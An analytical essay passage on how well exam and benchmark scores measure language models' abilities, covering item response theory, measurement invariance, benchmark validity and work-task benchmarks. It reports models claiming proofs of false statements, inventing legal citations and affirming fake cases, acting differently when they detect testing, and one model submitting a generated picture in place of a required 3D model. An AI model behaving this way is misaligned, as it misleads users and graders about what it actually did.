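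At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had too. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies had to submit their answers within a time limit and received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that nobody had helped its model and that the organisers had graded the solutions. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific enough that the organisers could contradict them if they were false.

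Deedy Das, an American investor, ran a private test on four other models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and reported a perfect 42 points for all four. Jurnalul, citing unnamed analysts, reports that AI agents based on Claude did the marking, which makes the result harder to trust. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues found that AI graders could inflate a model's score by a factor of up to 22. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own USAMO solutions 59%, while the final human-reviewed score was 47%. But it gave GPT-5.4's nearly perfect solutions 96%, against 95% after human review. AI graders seem most generous to flawed work, so Das's four perfect scores could be right, or some of the solutions could contain mistakes that an official grader would have caught.

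### What a new exam leaves open

A new exam rules out memorised answers if the model's training ended before anyone could have read the questions, the model cannot search the internet, and the questions really are new. The 2026 olympiads came close to meeting these conditions, and leakage cannot plausibly explain models' rise from under 5% on one USAMO to 95% on the next. Those scores show the best models can solve hard problems they have never seen.

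Newly written exams don't rule out practice. Exam boards make each year's exam like the last so that they can compare students from different years. A new SAT has new questions but tests the same skills in the same format, and a model may have practised those skills on more questions than any student could read in a lifetime. Chollet sees generality as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and by that standard a new exam in a familiar format tests very little generality.

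Even within mathematics, a model can get an excellent score on a new exam and still have a serious weakness. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test that asked models to prove false statements, which researchers made by altering results from papers published between February and April 2026. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | Did not claim to prove a false statement |
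|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Both sets of problems were new, so memorised answers cannot explain the gap. The false statements came from research papers and may well have been harder to judge than an olympiad problem, but a mathematician who couldn't judge them could still have passed by saying so. GPT-5.4 proved nearly everything on the olympiad, where every statement it had to prove was true, yet it claimed to have proved most of the false ones. GPT-5.5 did almost twice as well on the false statements, so this weakness may not last. The two models' olympiad scores were only three points apart and barely reflected this difference.

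## Whether the same score means the same ability in a person and a machine

Even on a newly written exam, a student and a language model can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. The usual scoring methods assume that some questions are harder than others, and exam makers determine which ones from people's answers. Researchers can test whether the same assumptions hold for machines, but they have done this far more often with personality questionnaires than with exams.

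### How exam makers calibrate questions

Exam makers try out new questions on large samples of students. More than 300 medical students answered each question in one published set from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes the same approach for ENEM, a Brazilian exam that millions of students take each year.

Exam makers then fit a formula from item response theory to the students' answers. A common version is

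P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question (or item), and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If a is 1 and her ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, her chance is 73%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance rises with ability. If a is close to zero, weak students do about as well as strong ones, so the item reveals little about either.

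Suppose an exam has ten items, all with a discrimination of 1. A student misses the three hardest and a language model misses the three easiest.

| Item | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer at ability 1.22 | Student | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | 97% | right | wrong |
| 2 | −1.75 | 95% | right | wrong |
| 3 | −1.25 | 92% | right | wrong |
| 4 | −0.75 | 88% | right | right |
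| 5 | −0.25 | 81% | right | right |
| 6 | 0.25 | 73% | right | right |
| 7 | 0.75 | 62% | right | right |
| 8 | 1.25 | 49% | wrong | right |
| 9 | 1.75 | 37% | wrong | right |
| 10 | 2.25 | 26% | wrong | right |

When all ten items have the same discrimination, the best estimate of ability is the value of t at which the chances of getting each item right add up to the number of right answers. The estimate doesn't depend on which answers were right. The student and the language model each got seven right, and the chances add up to seven when t is 1.22, so both get that estimate.

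We find the probability of each pattern by multiplying the probabilities of its ten results. For someone with an ability of 1.22, the student's pattern has a probability of about 6%, higher than any other pattern with exactly seven right answers. The language model's pattern has a probability of about 1 in 570,000. If a student produced it, her teacher might wonder whether she had filled in the first few answers on the wrong line.

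The estimate is also a poor predictor of the language model's future answers. Someone with an ability of 1.22 should nearly always get items like the first three right, but the language model got all three wrong.

More elaborate scoring formulas would treat the two patterns differently. If a formula allows some items to separate stronger from weaker test-takers better than others do, it gives those items more weight. If it also allows for guessing, as the SAT's does, right answers to hard items count for less when the test-taker has missed easy ones.

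### Which exam questions are hard for language models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult real exam questions were for students and for 21 language models. They used 667 questions from the USMLE, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and more than 2,700 from the SAT. They treated the models like a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from how many models got it right.

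The rank correlation between how hard questions are for models and how hard they are for students would be 1 if the order of difficulty were the same, and about 0 if the orders were unrelated. It was 0.13 for the USMLE, 0.39 for SAT Math, and about 0.3 for the other two sets.

| | USMLE | SAT Math |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with difficulty for students | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Share of all questions that over 90% of models got right | 75.6% | 54.6% |
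| The same share among the hardest third for students | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Share of the easiest third for students that most models got wrong | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because the exams were easy for the models. If nearly every model gets the same three quarters of the USMLE questions right, those questions are about equally easy for models, which leaves little variation in difficulty to compare with the students' results. The SAT data also sorted questions only into easy, medium and hard, which makes any correlation less precise.

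The pattern in the worked example, where the machine misses the easiest items, hardly appears in these results. Almost no question that was easy for students was hard for most of the models, though a single model's mistakes on easy questions would not show up in these averages. The main difference was that many questions that were hard for students were easy for nearly all the models. A right answer to one of these questions is good evidence of unusual ability in a medical student, but hardly any evidence that one language model is better than another.

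Some models also had combinations of results that would be strange in a person. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 71% of the USMLE questions correctly but only 23% of the SAT Math questions. Most people who could answer that many medical questions could also do much of high-school maths. Llama2-7B may have seen some of the medical questions in training, but either way, its medical score would be a poor basis for predicting its maths score.

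Li and colleagues asked language models to rate how hard exam questions are for students, giving each model the question and the correct answer. The models' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at answering the questions, but its ratings had a lower correlation with the students' results (0.34 against 0.44). Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test.

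The ratings were little better at predicting the models' own mistakes. A model had rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Testing for measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues use a formal definition of measurement invariance that the statistician William Meredith published in 1993. It requires that

F(X | trait = y, group = g) = F(X | trait = y)

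for every level y and every group g. X stands for the test-taker's answers, and F for their probability distribution. If we know how much of the trait a test-taker has, learning that it is a machine should not change our expectations about its answers.

To test for invariance, researchers often assume a simple linear relation between the trait and the score on an item:

X = intercept + loading × trait + error

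The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the score.

Suppose essay marks for students are 50 + 10 × writing ability, plus error. For language models, they are 65 + 10 × writing ability, plus error, perhaps because markers like tidy paragraphs and correct spelling. If a student and a model had the same writing ability, the model would score 15 points higher on average. If the multiplier for models were 2 instead of 10, a large improvement in a model's writing ability would hardly affect its marks.

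Nobody can observe writing ability directly, so researchers estimate the loadings from how answers to different items vary together. This method is factor analysis. If people who do well on one item also tend to do well on certain others, a common trait may explain why. To compare two groups, researchers usually add requirements one at a time:

1. The same items reflect the same traits in both groups (configural invariance).
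2. The loadings are equal (metric invariance).
3. The intercepts are equal too (scalar invariance).
4. The amount of error is also equal (residual invariance).

At each step, the researchers force the numbers to be equal and check how much worse the equations fit the data. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this with questionnaire answers that a language model produced for imaginary men and women. On an index where 1 is the best possible fit, the equations scored 0.954 at the first step, 0.953 at the second, and 0.932 when the intercepts had to be equal. The imaginary men and women seemed to have the same loadings, but probably not the same intercepts.

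According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers need to reach the third step, or its equivalent for answers in ordered categories, before they compare groups' scores directly. The essay example would pass the second step because its loadings are equal, but anyone who compared the marks would mistake the 15-point difference for a difference in writing ability.

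For questions scored right or wrong, difficulty and discrimination correspond roughly to the intercept and loading. Invariance would require each question to have the same difficulty and discrimination for people and models. Li and colleagues didn't formally test for invariance, but their USMLE results are hard to reconcile with it.

### The argument of Sühr and colleagues

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait without validating the test again for models. They compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number would not mean what it means in a person. They say the test could fail because its items might relate to the trait differently in models, or because the trait might not make sense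 for models at all.

The May 2026 version of their paper uses the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire that measures five personality traits, to illustrate the first problem. One of its 60 statements is "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness and little else. Sühr and colleagues took the human loadings from an earlier sample of 470 people, then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and calculated its loadings.

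| Trait | Loading for people | Loading for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that this statement cannot measure open-mindedness in GPT-4.

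I don't think this comparison is as informative as it looks, because 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person answering 100 times than like 100 people. The loadings for people describe how individuals differ. One person's repeated answers might vary with her mood or attention, and there is no reason for this variation to follow the five traits. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the statements, which the researchers had to leave out. They accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but say that they also found no invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different people.

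A machine can get a human-looking average score on a personality questionnaire without having the trait being measured. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average person scores between about 2.9 and 3.7 on each trait. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", which is worth 4, to every statement. Some statements are scored in reverse, so the same answer to "is quiet" counts as a 2 for extraversion. If half the statements for each trait are reversed, the model averages 3 on every trait and scores like an ordinary person, even though it has agreed that it is both outgoing and quiet.

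Language models tend to agree when they answer questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that this bias was as large as 1.5 points on the scale in earlier research on three models. It also cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers as they work through a questionnaire, apparently because they detect that they are being tested.

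Other results are more favourable to using human questionnaires. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that answered on behalf of particular people, using information about them. The weakest form of invariance, in which the same items reflect the same traits, mostly held, sometimes after the researchers removed a few items. This shows that models can reproduce the pattern of differences among people when given information about those differences, but not that a model without such information has a personality of its own.

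*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that invariance is a poor test for models because even groups of people often fail it. That is a good reason not to treat every failure as proof that models are unlike people. But scores are also hard to compare between groups of people who fail the test, so the objection doesn't make it any safer to compare people with machines.

All this evidence is about personality, and exams are different because their questions have right answers. A model can agree that it is inventive without being inventive, but solving an equation is itself a use of the ability a maths exam tests. The heart-rate analogy therefore fits personality questionnaires much better than maths exams. It is clearer what exams measure, and the more serious problem is whether we can predict from the questions a model gets right which others it will get right.

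Sühr and colleagues point out that this problem also affects comparisons between models. MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law could raise a model's overall score a lot. It would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had risen by the same amount.

### How carefully benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see whether researchers had provided the kind of evidence such conclusions need. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down by keyword, then with the help of a language model, and finally by hand. For each remaining paper, an expert recorded what ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, what the model had to do, how the researchers scored it, and what they concluded. In GSM8K, for example,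 the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a school word problem, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions covered concepts that researchers define in different ways, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Just under a third included results from people.

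The 53.4% of papers with some evidence of construct validity had to meet only a low standard, because the reviewers counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design reflected what users want. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers often disagreed. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

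Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a particular format, which can be difficult for a model. A model might lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format, and a researcher who looked only at the total score would underestimate its knowledge.

### Ranking models and counting right answers

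Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, defends benchmarks on other grounds in a 2025 book that Sühr and colleagues discuss. He argues that benchmarks have driven progress because they let researchers try any method and see which works best. For this purpose, a benchmark has to rank models correctly but doesn't have to measure a trait. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study that rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same.

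Sühr and colleagues reply that the stability of model rankings doesn't extend to comparisons between models and people. They cite evidence that rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data. A student and a language model learn from very different material, so a model that beats the student on one exam might do worse than the student on the next. Hardt's case is also weaker when applied to today's chatbots, because competing companies don't train their models on identical data.

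Someone might also reply that a right answer is an achievement, whatever produced it. A calculator is useful even though it lacks an accountant's feel for numbers. Similarly, if a language model proves a theorem, the theorem is proved whether or not the model has the same mathematical ability as a person.

A correct answer is enough when people want the answer itself. But people usually give exams to learn how the test-taker would do on other problems, since the examiners already have the answers. Kearns (2025) makes a similar point about mathematics benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Users care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes.

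### Calibrating a test on machines

Researchers could calibrate questions on a large sample of language models, as exam makers do with students, but nobody has settled what population of models to sample from.

Kearns gives several reasons to doubt that a set of AI models resembles a population of people. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would keep weaker ones out of the data. The average also changes much faster among models than among people, because models improve so quickly. And a model's size strongly affects nearly all its scores, so a statistical method meant to identify an ability may just be measuring size.

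Sühr and colleagues add that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are versions of a few original models. Calibrating a test on them would therefore involve far fewer than 4,500 independent test-takers. It is also unclear whether researchers should count each model as one test-taker or count each persona it can adopt separately.

Kearns tried to deal with size by including it in his equations. He used the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle to predict how the best models would do on puzzles he had held back. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. His method may be an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single kind of puzzle.

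### Demand scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use written descriptions to rate each question by what it demands. A question's difficulty therefore doesn't depend on who else has answered it, so they don't need to find a population of test-takers to measure it.

Each question is rated on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative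 reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings. This is much better than the models did at predicting how hard questions are for students, but here GPT-4o had a description and three examples for each level, and didn't have to guess how many people would fail.

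The researchers then calculated each model's ability from its own results. To measure knowledge of natural science, they took questions on which no other demand was higher and worked out how the model's success rate fell as the level of knowledge required rose. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B.

The model got 62% of these questions right. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. Adding new and better models to the comparison would lower the model's percentile but wouldn't change its ability.

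A profile of abilities can also explain why a model fails a question. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and its ability there is only 2, even though it meets the other three demands.

To test whether the scales were useful, Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. On familiar kinds of question, the predictions separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives did, and their stated probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, the predictions were substantially better than the alternatives. These results support the scales more strongly than a correlation with other benchmarks would, because the predictions could easily have failed on new kinds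 of question. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller, cheaper sets of test questions.

Questions from the GRE and the GMAT, a similar admission test, had low demand ratings on all the scales. A model that does well on them has shown that it can meet those demands, but its score doesn't show how much further its abilities go.

I think Zhou and colleagues' scales are the most promising replacement for human calibration so far, but calling them "absolute" is too strong. Adding copies of the same questions doesn't change a model's measured ability, but replacing them with different questions at the same level might. Two questions could both be at level 3 for logical reasoning, yet the wording of one could make it much harder for a particular model. The predictions on new benchmarks suggest that this problem doesn't make the scales useless, but all the questions were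 text, and most real tasks involve more than answering questions.

Researchers also can't yet use the scales to determine whether a person and a machine have the same ability, because all 15 test-takers were language models. If people answered the questions too, researchers could find a person and a model with the same profile and check whether they fail the same questions.

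## Whether exam scores predict performance at work

Colleges and licensing boards don't need to fully understand what an exam measures if its scores predict well enough how people will do. In studies of people, exam scores predict later grades fairly well but performance at work much less well, so the case for using them to predict a language model's performance at work is weak to begin with.

### Grades and careers

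In a College Board study of about 150,000 students at 110 colleges, Kobrin and colleagues (2008) found a correlation of 0.35 between SAT scores and first-year college grades. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) High school grades predicted first-year grades about as well, with a correlation of 0.36, and combining them with SAT scores raised the correlation to 0.46.

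These figures are lower than they would be among everyone who took the SAT, because colleges had already used the scores to choose their students. If a college admits only people with very high scores, its students hardly differ in their scores, and most of the differences in their grades must come from something else. This problem is called restriction of range. A standard correction is

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

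where r is the correlation among admitted students, R is the estimate for all applicants, and u is how many times more widely the applicants' scores spread than the admitted students' scores. If r is 0.35 and u is 1.5, R is about 0.49. The correction assumes that the students who were turned away would have followed the same pattern, which nobody can observe. Using a more elaborate version, Kobrin and colleagues estimated 0.53 for the SAT, 0.54 for high school grades and 0.62 for both. A correlation of 0.53 means that SAT scores account for about 28% of the variation in first-year grades.

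The LSAT has a similar record. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, reported an uncorrected median correlation of 0.36 between LSAT scores and first-year law school grades in 2010.

Predicting who will be a good lawyer is harder than predicting law school grades. In *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2011), Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck identified 26 things that effective lawyers do well, such as researching the law, negotiating, listening and managing their own work. They then collected ratings of about 1,100 law graduates and students, many of them from supervisors and colleagues. LSAT scores predicted first-year grades but correlated only weakly with ratings on a minority of the 26. A personality questionnaire and a test of judgement in workplace situations predicted more of them, though also modestly. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which lowers every correlation,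 but this doesn't explain why the LSAT predicted the same ratings less well than the other two tests did.

*Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared new Nevada lawyers' bar exam results with ratings by supervisors, peers and judges, and found that the multiple-choice and essay scores had little relationship with effectiveness. Restriction of range is a particular problem here, because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers and never get rated. The exam might still keep out some people who would have been dangerous lawyers. But the study doesn't support the idea that a lawyer who scored 298 is better than one who scored 270.

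### What examiners can take for granted

Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, has an entrance exam with a multiple-choice test, a written judgment and an interview. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates must have a law degree, a pass in another professional legal exam, at least five years' experience in the field and a clean criminal record before they can take it. The exam only has to distinguish between people who already meet these requirements.

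Every licensing exam relies on something similar, even if it is unwritten. Anyone who has finished law school can be expected to remember yesterday's phone call, notice that a page of the contract is missing and know that a lawyer can only cite cases that exist. Testing these skills also wouldn't help examiners separate strong candidates from weak ones, because every candidate would get the questions right. A well-made exam for people therefore omits many skills that people share but a machine might lack.

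Some of what the bar exam omits would be hard to test in anyone. Ma and Mandal say that quality in legal work is often implicit and depends on experience and knowing the client.

Sühr and colleagues argue that tests that predict how people perform may not predict how models perform. They cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not match their rankings on related tasks. Exams should predict performance better than attitude questionnaires do, because answering a legal question correctly is already part of legal work.

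### Legal work and invented cases

The models' results on the Polish exam depended on which part they took. Karp and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, under the same rules as the human candidates in 2025, with software that could search Polish public procurement law. The models did well enough on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the part that required writing a judgment. Karp and colleagues describe the same pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but wrote court petitions that specialists found incomplete or procedurally deficient.

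The best-known fault in models' legal work is that they invent laws and precedents, and models with better exam marks do not always do this less. In the Japanese essay trial described earlier, Choi and colleagues had a law graduate check every law and precedent the models mentioned. These are the results when the models got only the question.

| Model | Average mark out of 100 | Laws and precedents mentioned | Share invented or misstated |
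|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 681 | 34.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 144 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 103 | 11.7% |

The model with the best marks had the worst record on citations. It cited far more law than the others, which may have helped its marks. A marker reading for legal reasoning could also easily miss a wrong case number. When the researchers supplied the relevant statutes, o3's share fell to 22.8%. Connecting a model to a legal library helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Karp and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in three commercial research tools, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

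Courts have punished lawyers for relying on such output. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. They filed the brief before the release of GPT-4, the model that made headlines for its bar exam results. The problem continued after better models came out. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Courts in many countries have dealt with hundreds of similar filings. We can't tell from these cases how often models invent citations, since nobody counts the briefs in which a model got everything right or a lawyer caught the mistake. But they do show that a single invented case can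 have more serious consequences in court than losing a few marks on an exam.

A newer benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, gives a model a detailed legal assignment and several documents. Any material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the model's score on the main measure to zero. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This is a company's account of its own product. The claim would also hold if the pass rates were only 10% and 4%, so it doesn't show how often either model's work was usable.

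### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes the clearest experiment on the gap between exam scores and practice. Andrew Bean and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each had a different language model to help them (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants read everyday medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

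| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | no worse than with a model |

The people with a model did worse at naming conditions than those without one. When the models were given the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition nearly every time, so they had the necessary knowledge. In conversation, people often left out important symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models also often suggested a relevant condition among others, and people failed to pick it out.

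A doctor takes a history by asking about what the patient has not mentioned, whereas an exam question puts all the relevant facts in a paragraph and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. Bean and colleagues found that high scores on medical exam questions, and even conversations with simulated patients, did not predict how real people would fare.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking follow-up questions. The trial is also weak evidence about doctors who use a model, since a doctor would know which symptoms to report. But it is unusually good at separating a model's knowledge from people's use of it, because the only change was to add a person between the same models and scenarios.

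### Testing paid work directly

If exam scores don't reliably predict how well models perform at work, researchers can test them on work tasks instead, as two benchmarks from 2025 do. OpenAI built GDPval from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to America's GDP. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do on Upwork. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two.

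| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240 past freelance projects |
| Typical work | Research, reports, spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts choose the AI's work, the human's or a tie | Experts decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the human's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

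A GDPval task might be to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, using a supplied price list and relevant international standards that must be found online. One RLI project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five product animations, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

The same model can score very differently on GDPval and RLI. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but it completed only 2.5% of RLI projects to the required standard.

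Grading explains little of this, because both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's and give credit for matching it. The results within the RLI also count against project length as an explanation. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and easily completed some that take a person hours.

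The type of work is a better explanation. GDPval's reports and spreadsheets suit systems that learned mostly from text, while RLI projects require a model to operate design software and notice when a picture or a sound is wrong. The models also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux computers they used.

Both benchmarks leave out a lot of ordinary work. The model gets all its instructions at the start, produces one set of files and never has to ask the client what they meant. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, but not that AI can take over whole jobs.

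### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47% of its comparisons, according to CoinGeek. Five months later the record was 74%.

More recent GDPval results are harder to compare with human work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads an independent version of the benchmark with an Elo rating of 1866, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The rating is based on how often a model's work beats other models' work. When Brand and Burnham described this version, an AI judged the work and none of it was done by humans, so a higher rating did not show that a model had caught up with professionals. OpenAI also has an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which it says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

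The RLI still compares each result with a freelancer's. Its best score rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026.

| Model | Projects done at least as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
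| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first models had an hour per project and little useful software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first models and scored only about 4%, so most of the later improvement probably came from better models.

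People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human judges' rate. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted that. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges have trouble using the same software as AI workers do.

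Even 41.3% applies only to this sample of projects, which includes no physical work, client meetings or projects that last for months. According to Scale AI, models do best at audio, reports, looking up data and images such as logos. They have the most trouble when many files have to fit together, as in the plans for a house.

### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation is that exams measure the wrong thing. On this view, a model answers bar questions in a way that has little to do with practising law, so its score isn't evidence about legal work. The results for o3 give this some support, since it wrote the best essays of the three models but also cited the most false law. The finding that bar scores barely predict how good human lawyers are supports it too.

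The other explanation is that exams measure a real part of the job, and that models have been slower to acquire the rest. The medical trial fits this better, because the models had the knowledge but people didn't get it from them because of how the conversations went. The RLI scores fit it too. Models did very well on exams long before they could produce an acceptable video or floor plan, and then their scores for finished projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Such quick progress is hard to explain if their exam knowledge was an illusion, although design work may depend less on that knowledge than law or medicine does.

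Late-2026 results favour the second explanation, but models still fall short on the rest of the job. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require gathering context and using tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one small organisation, but its staff know what good work on these tasks looks like.

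The ways models fall short may also be changing. After early access to Fable 5.2, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations and are harder to describe. That is one experienced user's impression, and the legal benchmark has a rule on invented citations, which suggests that its makers still consider these worth guarding against.

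Restriction of range now affects models' exam scores too. Claude Opus 5.5 came within four points of full marks on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 Japanese bar exam, so Fable 5.2 could have beaten it by four points at most, yet Fable completed almost twice as many freelance projects. The best models' scores have so little room to vary that they could hardly predict anything, even if every point reflected knowledge that lawyers use. Comparing GPT-3.5 with Fable 5.2 would restore the range, and the model with the higher score would certainly be the better worker. But newer models have improved at nearly everything at once, so that comparison would not show that the prediction depended on the exam.

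## Combining many tests to measure generality

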